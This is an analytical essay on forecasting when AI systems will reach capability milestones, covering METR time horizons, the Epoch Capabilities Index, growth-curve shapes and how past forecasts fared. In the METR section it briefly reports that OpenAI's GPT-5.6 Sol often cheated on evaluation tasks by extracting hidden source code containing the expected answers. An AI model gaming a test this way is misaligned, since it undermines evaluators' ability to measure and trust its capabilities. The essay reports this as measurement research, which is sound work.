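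Researchers dispute how much of the gain from post-training is new ability. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. The fine-tuned versions' published scores were higher by 27 points on average. This lead almost disappeared after Wang and Heckel gave every model the same short course of reinforcement learning. The training began with a single solved example. Each model then answered the benchmark's questions many times and received a reward for agreeing with its own most common answer, so this stage didn't use the correct answers.

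The researchers conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. But the equalising step was itself reinforcement learning, so the base model may have caught up by acquiring the same ability in the same way. Scores on questions left out of this training were nearly as high, which rules out simple overfitting but does not show which explanation is correct. The main experiments also used small models already specialised in mathematics, which may have had more latent ability for training to bring out than a general model would.

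The distinction hardly matters when forecasting a released system's score, since the developer will already have done the training. The forecaster should record compute spent on reinforcement learning separately and fit the curve only to models with comparable post-training. The forecaster should not add the latest gain from reinforcement learning to the forecast for every future model, because reinforcement-learning curves level off, each at its own limit.

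Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In Wang and Heckel's comparison, models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, kept a consistent advantage even after equal training, which suggests that a good teacher provides a more lasting benefit than familiarity. The student's pretraining compute does not include the compute used to produce the teacher, so a curve based on ordinary models will predict too low a score for the student.

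Including students in the fit also distorts forecasts for other models, because students raise the scores of small models and can make a modest amount of compute look like enough to reach a milestone. It may be enough for a company that copies a system already past the milestone, but the first company to reach it has no such teacher. A forecast of the first success should leave students out of the fit, while a forecast of how much compute later developers will need should rely mainly on them. Developers don't always say whether they used a teacher, so the forecaster may have to make both fits with some models unclassified.

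### Computation and tools at answer time

A model can score higher without further training if it does more work on each question. Ruan and colleagues fitted curves for GSM8K accuracy with ordinary prompts and with chain-of-thought prompts, which show the model worked examples so that it writes out its reasoning before answering. For a Llama 2 model trained with 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the curves imply that chain of thought raises accuracy from 6% to 17%. With ten times the training compute, it raises accuracy from 17% to 60%. A forecaster who added the smaller model's 11-point gain to the larger model's ordinary score would predict 28% instead of 60%.

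Forecasts based on short answers are too low for systems that reason at length, and the error can grow with scale. If newer models in the sample also had larger budgets per answer, the trend is too steep for a milestone with a fixed budget. Forecasters can correct for this by using the same limit on attempts, tokens or cost in the data and in the milestone, and by fitting a separate curve for each method of answering. Ruan and colleagues did this successfully for chain of thought and for taking a vote among five answers, but they leave methods that use more computation to future work.

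Tools have a similar effect. Pimpale and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair problems from real software. With a simple scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files, it solved about 33% of the problems. With the best public scaffold known to use the same model, it solved 62.2%. Pretraining compute was the same in both cases, so no scaling law based on it could explain the difference.

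The team dealt with this by publishing two forecasts for January 2026. Results from its own scaffold alone gave 54% on SWE-bench Verified, and adding the best publicly reported results gave 87%. The lower forecast is based on a fair comparison of models but understates what a determined user could get from them. The higher one is closer to the public frontier, but part of its trend comes from improvements in scaffolds, which may not continue at the same rate. On Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, the two forecasts were closer, at 55% and 66%. The team thinks this is because people had put much less effort into scaffolds for that test. If so, even the higher forecast could be too low once people put in more effort.

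## Putting a date on a milestone

In the tests by Pimpale and colleagues, release date predicted the capability factor of the best models better than training compute did. Most users of forecasts also want dates. A government drafting a law needs to know when systems will reach a certain level, not how much compute it will take to train them. A forecaster can get a date directly by extending a trend over calendar time, but this requires more assumptions than extending a scaling law.

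### What a trend over time assumes

A scaling law relates performance to compute, and it can hold regardless of when developers use that compute. A trend over time also depends on how fast spending on compute grows, how much algorithms and data improve, and how much effort developers put into the skills being tested. A chip shortage or a pause in training can therefore break the trend without changing the scaling law.

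Suppose the length of task the best system can complete is proportional to compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute doubles twice a year and efficiency doubles once, the task length doubles every four months. If budgets tighten and compute doubles only once a year, the task length doubles every six months. If compute stops growing, it doubles every twelve months. A date based on a four-month doubling time would then be far too early. In practice the delay would probably be longer, since Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured gain from algorithms appears only at larger scale.

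### How METR measures the time horizon

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. In January 2026, METR adopted Time Horizon 1.1, a version with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. It pays professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one person who needs an hour and another who needs four give a time of two hours. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher estimates the time. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. As METR (2026) explains in a post on its statistical method, it fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

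$$p = \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\bigr)$$

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

$$h_{80} = h \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 0.6, which is a shallow curve. Extending the curve to 99% success would give a horizon of roughly 20 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

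The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long a system can work unattended. One of the measure's main authors complains in METR (2026) that readers overstate its precision. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean even odds on every task of that length. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is a little over two hours. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

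The trend is the line through the best models' horizons, plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date. METR (2026) gives its slope as a doubling time.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The last two rows differ mainly because METR changed the tasks. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper. The new version reuses the old estimates for models from before 2023.

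Part of the fast growth since 2024 may also come from an easy stretch of the time-horizon scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On METR's new tasks, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024) to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). That is six doublings, more than two of them below 30 minutes.

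The doubling times in the table also predate a correction METR made in March 2026. Its fitting procedure had penalized large values of β, which made every curve a little too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, so growth looked slightly too fast. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. Over the six doublings since GPT-4o, a cut of that size would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to roughly 94.

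### Where the test runs out

METR's margins of error are widest for the most capable models. Its interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under 3 hours to over 12. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR has timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the horizons of the best models of 2025.

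Near the top of the test, the fitted curve matters as much as the results. METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. Unexpected failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length if there are too few long tasks to constrain it. METR also tried leaving out the tasks it had made public. Most models' 50% horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done so well on five public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks.

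In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) called the test nearly saturated. In May it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The next month, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates and considered none of them robust.

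| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by more than four and a half doublings. At 89 days per doubling, this one scoring decision makes a difference of more than a year of progress.

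METR published a new version of the chart on 20 November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the post METR released that day, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A forecaster who uses a time horizon of one working month as a milestone now has to specify the mixture of tasks.

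### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index avoids the need for very long tasks by combining many existing benchmarks. It uses a method from educational testing called item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the researchers give the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability:

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ answers } j \text{ correctly}) = \sigma\bigl(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\bigr)$$

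θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The main index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, and a computer estimates all the values together. Two models need not have taken the same tests, provided that other models link the tests they did take. When everyone has mastered one benchmark, a harder one can take over without breaking the series. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

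The formula converts an index score into an expected benchmark score, which can serve as a milestone. For example, on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1 per index point, a model with an index score of 145 would score 18%. If the best models start at 145 and gain 15 index points a year, they will reach 160, and so a benchmark score of 50%, after one year. A score of 80% requires another 14 index points, or 11 more months.

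The top score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, compared with about 8 before that. To check whether this acceleration was real, Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to the early part of each of four series and scored their predictions for the following six months. For three of the series (the main index, METR's horizons and the mathematics index), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. For METR's series, the lines were fitted to the logarithm of the horizon. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

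The fourth series, based on an unusual machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts and no external tools, conditions that developers have not targeted with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. But the three series that did accelerate are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The faster trend is therefore a poor basis for dating a milestone in work that a computer can't score.

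### What a changing leader shows

Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead on the Epoch index changed hands 17 times, or about once every seven weeks, while the top score followed a steady trend. This looks like good evidence that trends across developers predict when the field will reach a milestone, whoever gets there first. If the trend had depended on one company, the top score should have departed from it whenever that company fell behind.

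Some of this steadiness is statistical, because the top score is the maximum over several companies and varies less than each company's own best score. If four companies' best models scattered independently around a common line with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the four would average about 3 points above the line, with a standard deviation of about 2. The company in the lead would also change often by chance alone.

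The common line could have two causes, and the trend would look the same under either. Any competent team with similar compute may reach the same level whatever its methods (path independence). Or the companies may use much the same methods, because they read the same papers, hire one another's staff and buy the same chips.

Epoch AI's result on reasoning models favors the second explanation. Models without the new training improved at half the speed or less, so method did matter. The field stayed on one trend because the leading companies all adopted the method soon after it appeared. Anthropic also acts as if copying matters. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could speed up other developers. Anthropic would have little reason to do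 so if its rivals would reach the same level at the same time anyway.

Forecasters don't need to settle the question to predict only when the first company will reach a milestone, as long as methods continue to spread. The question matters if the forecast is about a single company that is cut off from the others, or about a future in which all companies keep their methods secret.

### Working out a date

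Suppose the milestone is a 50% time horizon of 167 hours, about one working month, on tasks like METR's. If h₀ is the present horizon and D is the doubling time, the wait is

$$D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{167 \text{ hours}}{h_0}\right)$$

Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon is a reasonable starting point because it already includes the March correction and is below the 16-hour limit. Going from 12 to 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, counted from February 2026. For 80% success, the starting point is 1 hour 10 minutes, and reaching 167 hours takes 7.2 doublings.

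| Doubling time | Basis | 167 hours at 50% success | 167 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | June 2027 | August 2028 |
| 196 days | Models since 2019 | February 2028 | December 2029 |
| 207 days | Close to the original paper's seven months | April 2028 | February 2030 |

The choice of period moves the 50% date by more than a year. Errors in the starting point matter less. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were 6 hours instead of 12, every date would be one doubling later, or three to seven months. The penalty in METR's old procedure has an even smaller effect. A doubling time of 94 days instead of 89 moves the first date from early to late January 2027.

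By 20 November 2026, the first three rates would have brought the horizon to 113, 55 and 33 hours. All three exceed the longest task in Time Horizon 1.1, so that test could no longer show which rate was right. Even at the slowest rate, the horizon would have passed the test's 16-hour limit within three months of February.

The 80% column assumes that the 80% horizon doubles as quickly as the 50% horizon, and METR says the two trends are very similar. The level of the 80% horizon is less certain, because "80% success on tasks of this length" can mean 80% success on a task of average difficulty or an average of 80% across all tasks of that length. Suppose a model solves half the tasks of a certain length 98% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. A task of average difficulty lies midway between the two on the logistic scale, and the model solves it 85% of the time. Its average success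 rate across all the tasks is only 69%, so it meets an 80% requirement only in the first sense.

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's data, estimates both versions. For what seems to be Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 5 minutes for a random one, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. Replacing 42 minutes with 5 would delay every date in the last column by three doublings, which is nine months at the fastest rate and about 20 months if the horizon doubles every 196 days. But the low figure is doubtful, because a statistician who works with METR replied that a similar statistical model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, and suggested that the reanalysis treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. The random-task definition is still the better one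 for someone planning to rely on a system, since users don't get to choose tasks of average difficulty.

A working month on this scale also differs from a month of an employee's job. METR compares its times to how long a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project would take, and its tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can score. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, but it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, so the date for a less familiar kind of work could easily be a year or two later than the one in the table.

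### Exponential or S-shaped growth

All the dates in the table assume a constant doubling time. The reanalysis tried four shapes for the growth of ability: steady, accelerating, a flexible power law, and an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. All four fitted METR's results equally well. The forecast date for a one-month horizon at 50% success was September 2028 with steady growth, November 2027 with accelerating growth, and January 2028 with the power law. With the S-shaped curve, models almost never reached that horizon. The three dates depend on the post's own estimates of present ability, so only the differences between them are relevant to the table.

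The algebra of the S-shaped curve shows why the data can't decide. Suppose the horizon follows a logistic curve with a ceiling H:

$$h(t) = \frac{H}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

Long before the midpoint t₀, this curve is practically the exponential H e^{r(t − t₀)}. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves that exponential unchanged, so early data can't distinguish the two curves. When the horizon has reached a fraction h/H of its ceiling, it is below the exponential by the same fraction. With a ceiling of 120 hours, systems would never reach a working month. Yet at 12 hours the shortfall would be only 10%, which is small compared with METR's intervals, which often extend to a factor of two in each direction. This difficulty is one of METR's reasons for not fitting such curves.

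A team from the Wharton School fitted an S-curve to METR's time-horizon series in early 2026. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) reports that the series had already passed its inflection point, after which each month should bring a smaller gain than the last. But the next gain was larger. The horizon rose by 106 minutes from GPT-5 (August 2025) to Opus 4.5 (November 2025), then by about 400 minutes to Opus 4.6 (February 2026). This evidence is weakened by the results on private tasks alone, where the second gain shrinks to about 110 minutes. Even so, that gain took only two and a half months, compared with three and a half for the first, so the lower figure also shows no slowing.

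The team also proposed a more complex model that treats basic and reasoning abilities separately. Its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then level off, so the spring results could not test it. The continued exponential growth that Newsroom America describes in November counts against the model, though METR had changed the tasks by then. The team said it aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of its own. The algebra supports the claim of fragility, but the team was wrong to date the slowdown from data that could not reveal one.

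Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) makes this argument more generally. Alexander accepts that no exponential lasts forever, but says this doesn't tell us when growth will slow. He cites two other trends that experts repeatedly and wrongly predicted would level off: the fall in birth rates, in United Nations projections, and the rate at which countries install solar power, in official forecasts. He argues that anyone who claims AI will stay below some level should either model the causes of progress or admit ignorance and use a neutral default.

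His default is Lindy's law, the rule that a process of unknown cause will probably last about as long again as it already has. In his version, a trend that has lasted *a* years has an *a*/(*a* + *s*) chance of lasting at least *s* more. Counting from 2019, AI progress had lasted seven years, so it had a 7/9, or 78%, chance of continuing for at least two more.

The 89-day doubling time describes a trend that began in 2024 and was a little over two years old when Alexander wrote in May 2026. It had to last eight more months to reach a working month by January 2027, which the formula gives a probability of about 78%. The slower trend since 2019 had to last until February 2028, which has a probability of about 80%. The rule therefore supports the early date no more than the late one. It is also meant for people who know nothing about the cause of a trend, and forecasters know something about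 what AI progress costs.

### The argument from rising costs

The philosopher Toby Ord has made the strongest case for a slowdown on these grounds. Developers began reinforcement learning for reasoning with very little compute. Ord estimated in October 2025 that they had already increased that compute about a millionfold, while at most doubling the total cost of training. In round numbers, a company that spends 100 units on pretraining and 0.0001 on reinforcement learning can increase the latter a millionfold and spend 200 in total. A further tenfold increase would bring the total to 1,100, and another millionfold increase is out of reach.

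Reasoning models also cost more to use, because they write much more text for each answer and the user pays for that text. Ord has noted that some models' cost per hour of work is already approaching a person's. If a system's longest successful tasks cost more than hiring someone to do them, it may reach the milestone years before anyone finds it worth using for such tasks.

This argument fits Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up when reasoning models appeared. If the speed-up came from a cheap increase that companies can make only once, the doubling time should return towards its older value once that increase is used up. If it had risen from 89 days to 196 at the start of July 2026, models would reach the working month at 50% success in late August 2027 instead of January 2027.

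There are two good replies. First, the price of a given level of performance has tended to fall quickly after a system first reaches it. Second, higher spending per answer can't explain most of the growth in METR's horizons. GPT-4o's horizon levels off at around ten minutes however much text it is allowed to write, while GPT-5's exceeds two hours, so GPT-5 can do things that GPT-4o couldn't do with any affordable amount of extra computation. Neither reply shows that training budgets can keep growing at the recent rate.

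The latest evidence from inside a company suggests faster growth. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the Epoch index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. That would weaken the link between rising costs and slower progress. However, the estimate includes unreleased models, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* grants that the public models alone could be read as a steady trend with a single jump. Anthropic's redactions also keep outsiders from checking much of the reasoning.

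Records of everyday work suggest the opposite. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI released on tasks inside the company. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than an extension of METR's chart would predict. The data cover only four months at one company, which is too short a period to yield a reliable doubling time, and they measure different work from METR's tests. But a reader who wants to know when AI will do a month of real research should still start from data like these.

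## How past forecasts turned out

When forecasts give different dates for the same milestone, readers can check how earlier forecasts by the same people or method turned out. The check is fair only if the forecasters fixed the question in advance, gave a probability or an interval, and chose a result that others can verify. Comparing the earlier forecasts with a plain extrapolation of the trend also shows whether the forecasters improved on it.

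### Scoring a probability and an interval

For a yes-or-no question, a common measure is the Brier score:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

The Brier score for a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. One question asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%. Those probabilities give Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. A single bad score proves little, since an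 event with a true probability of 2.3% still happens about once in 43 times.

The same caution applies to forecast intervals. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that would be reported by the end of the year. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she gave a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect 40% of results to fall outside a 20th-to-80th percentile range, half of them above it.

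The longest measured horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending it to the end of 2026 using METR's doubling times on the original tasks gives about 20 hours with the trend since 2019, 26 hours with the trend since 2023, and 62 hours with the trend since 2024. Plain extrapolation therefore also required judging which trend to extend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that she started from the long-run trend and raised her median because progress might have sped up.

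By March she considered the forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, and even the slowest of the three rates would bring that to about 38 hours by year's end. The model had also solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

METR's official figures may never show whether Cotra's range was right, because its June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol fell below or above that range depending on how METR treated the model's cheating.

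### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress before. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group created the MATH benchmark, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Paid forecasters predicted what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%, and they expected 12.7% by June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. The forecasters had assigned very low probability to scores that high on either benchmark. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than forecast, while resistance to deliberately altered images improved somewhat more slowly.

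The MATH result came from Minerva, which its developers released on the day the question closed. Until then the best score was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But Minerva's score was surprising even compared with a longer-range forecast. Steinhardt had paid another group, Samotsvety, to forecast the MATH score in 2026, and Minerva's 50.3% in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

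Forecasters did better the following year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reported that the June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his own forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again, even though they had an extra month of information. Steinhardt also ranked AI experts from the 2022 tournament above its superforecasters, but the 2024 results weren't available yet, so he compared their predictions with Metaculus's forecasts for that year.

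The actual results later supported that ranking for AI questions.

| Outcome in the 2022 tournament | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. For 2024, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Their low forecasts for AI therefore did not come from general pessimism about technology. Across all 38 questions with known results, the two groups were about equally accurate.

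The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel shows a similar pattern. It has over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the median expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Benjamin Todd, a panel member who writes about AI, puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. The benchmark's problems change over time, which may explain the difference between the two scores.

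Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and only company leaders generally overestimated it. He had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Of his five formal forecasts, three fell within his interval or still could, and the other two were much too slow.

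The largest error Todd reports concerns research mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026 an AI system seems to have solved one, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the result. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

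### A year of mostly accurate forecasts

Forecasters did much better on benchmarks in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions of 421 people, most of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, with the year-end results. The table gives the starting values that participants saw in the survey.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
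|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems, human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

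Many participants knew about OpenAI's o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to about 72% while the survey was open, so they had less progress left to predict on those two tests than the table suggests. Still, a forecast of no further change would have been far too low on every benchmark, even starting from o3's scores.

The forecast of annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was too low by almost half. Part of the error arose because the survey used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the correct starting value was $6.4 billion. Even from that value, the threefold yearly growth that the bolder participants assumed would have given only $19.2 billion. The forecasts of public concern were too high, at more than three times the actual result.

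### Forecasts that were too fast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. In the scenario, the group predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system reached only 74.5%.

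In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the predictions its AI 2027 scenario had made for 2025. It calculated a pace for each one, where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 0.65. The scenario's year of explosive progress begins 21 months after publication and ends after 32. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 49 months, which moves that period to late 2027 through mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, the group expected mid-2028 to mid-2030.

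The 65% depends on how the graders weighted the predictions. They averaged within categories first because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The grade for time horizons also depends on which version of the forecast the graders use. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as in the group's original published graph, which contained an error, but 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the underlying model.

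In August the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). But it had also removed some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, where SWE-bench had been well behind schedule. Some of the increase may come from that removal rather than faster progress. The group says the scenario's biggest error was on public concern about AI, and acknowledges that the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described.

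AI 2027 could be a good forecast even if the pace is well below 1. Todd points out that it described its authors' most likely course of events, which comes earlier than their median date. The median date for a milestone is often later than the most likely date because the milestone can be delayed by decades but can't arrive before today.

Todd suggests that readers would have done pretty well to interpret company leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months. This rule comes from short forecasts, and nobody knows whether it also works for long ones. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 may provide a test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* judged it about 6% likely, but first had to supply a definition precise enough to check. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted human-level AI by 2027. Two years later, *Situational Awareness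 a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of the essay's major predictions as on track, four as undecided, and one as clearly wrong, which was that openly released models would fade.

Forecasts of wider economic effects are harder to classify as fast or slow. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with $18 billion in the AI 2027 scenario, but its valuation reached $500 billion months later than in the scenario. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the two had passed $100 billion by July. His own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on total output or employment by now.

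### Why the forecasts missed

Several forecasts underestimated progress because a trend had sped up. In early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. He also misread low scores. On the logistic scale used for S-shaped curves, going from 2% to 4% is a gain of 0.71, close to the 0.81 gain from 10% to 20% and much larger than the 0.20 gain from 10% to 12%. A forecaster who sees a benchmark score double from 2% to 4% and expects two more points next time will predict far too low a score. Epoch AI suspects that many participants got Cybench wrong partly because they reasoned only that the test was hard and did not extend the trend.

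A new training method can make even the right trend useless for a while. Cotra registered her 2025 predictions about a week before OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, and her forecasts were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) gives older examples. An influential 2013 economics paper assumed that computers could do only tasks whose rules programmers had written out. The computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do listed neither programming nor mathematics.

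Steinhardt published his 2022 forecast for the MATH benchmark together with the improvements he expected, such as larger models and better ways of prompting them to reason. This let him check later whether his accuracy was luck. Most of the improvements happened and had roughly the effects he predicted, though he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more text.

Faulty tests can make progress look slower than it is. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but all the models that Epoch AI had run solved only 87% of the problems between them, so a single system would have had to beat their combined total. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions explained the shortfall. OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the 138 problems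 audited had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, enough to hold scores below about 84%.

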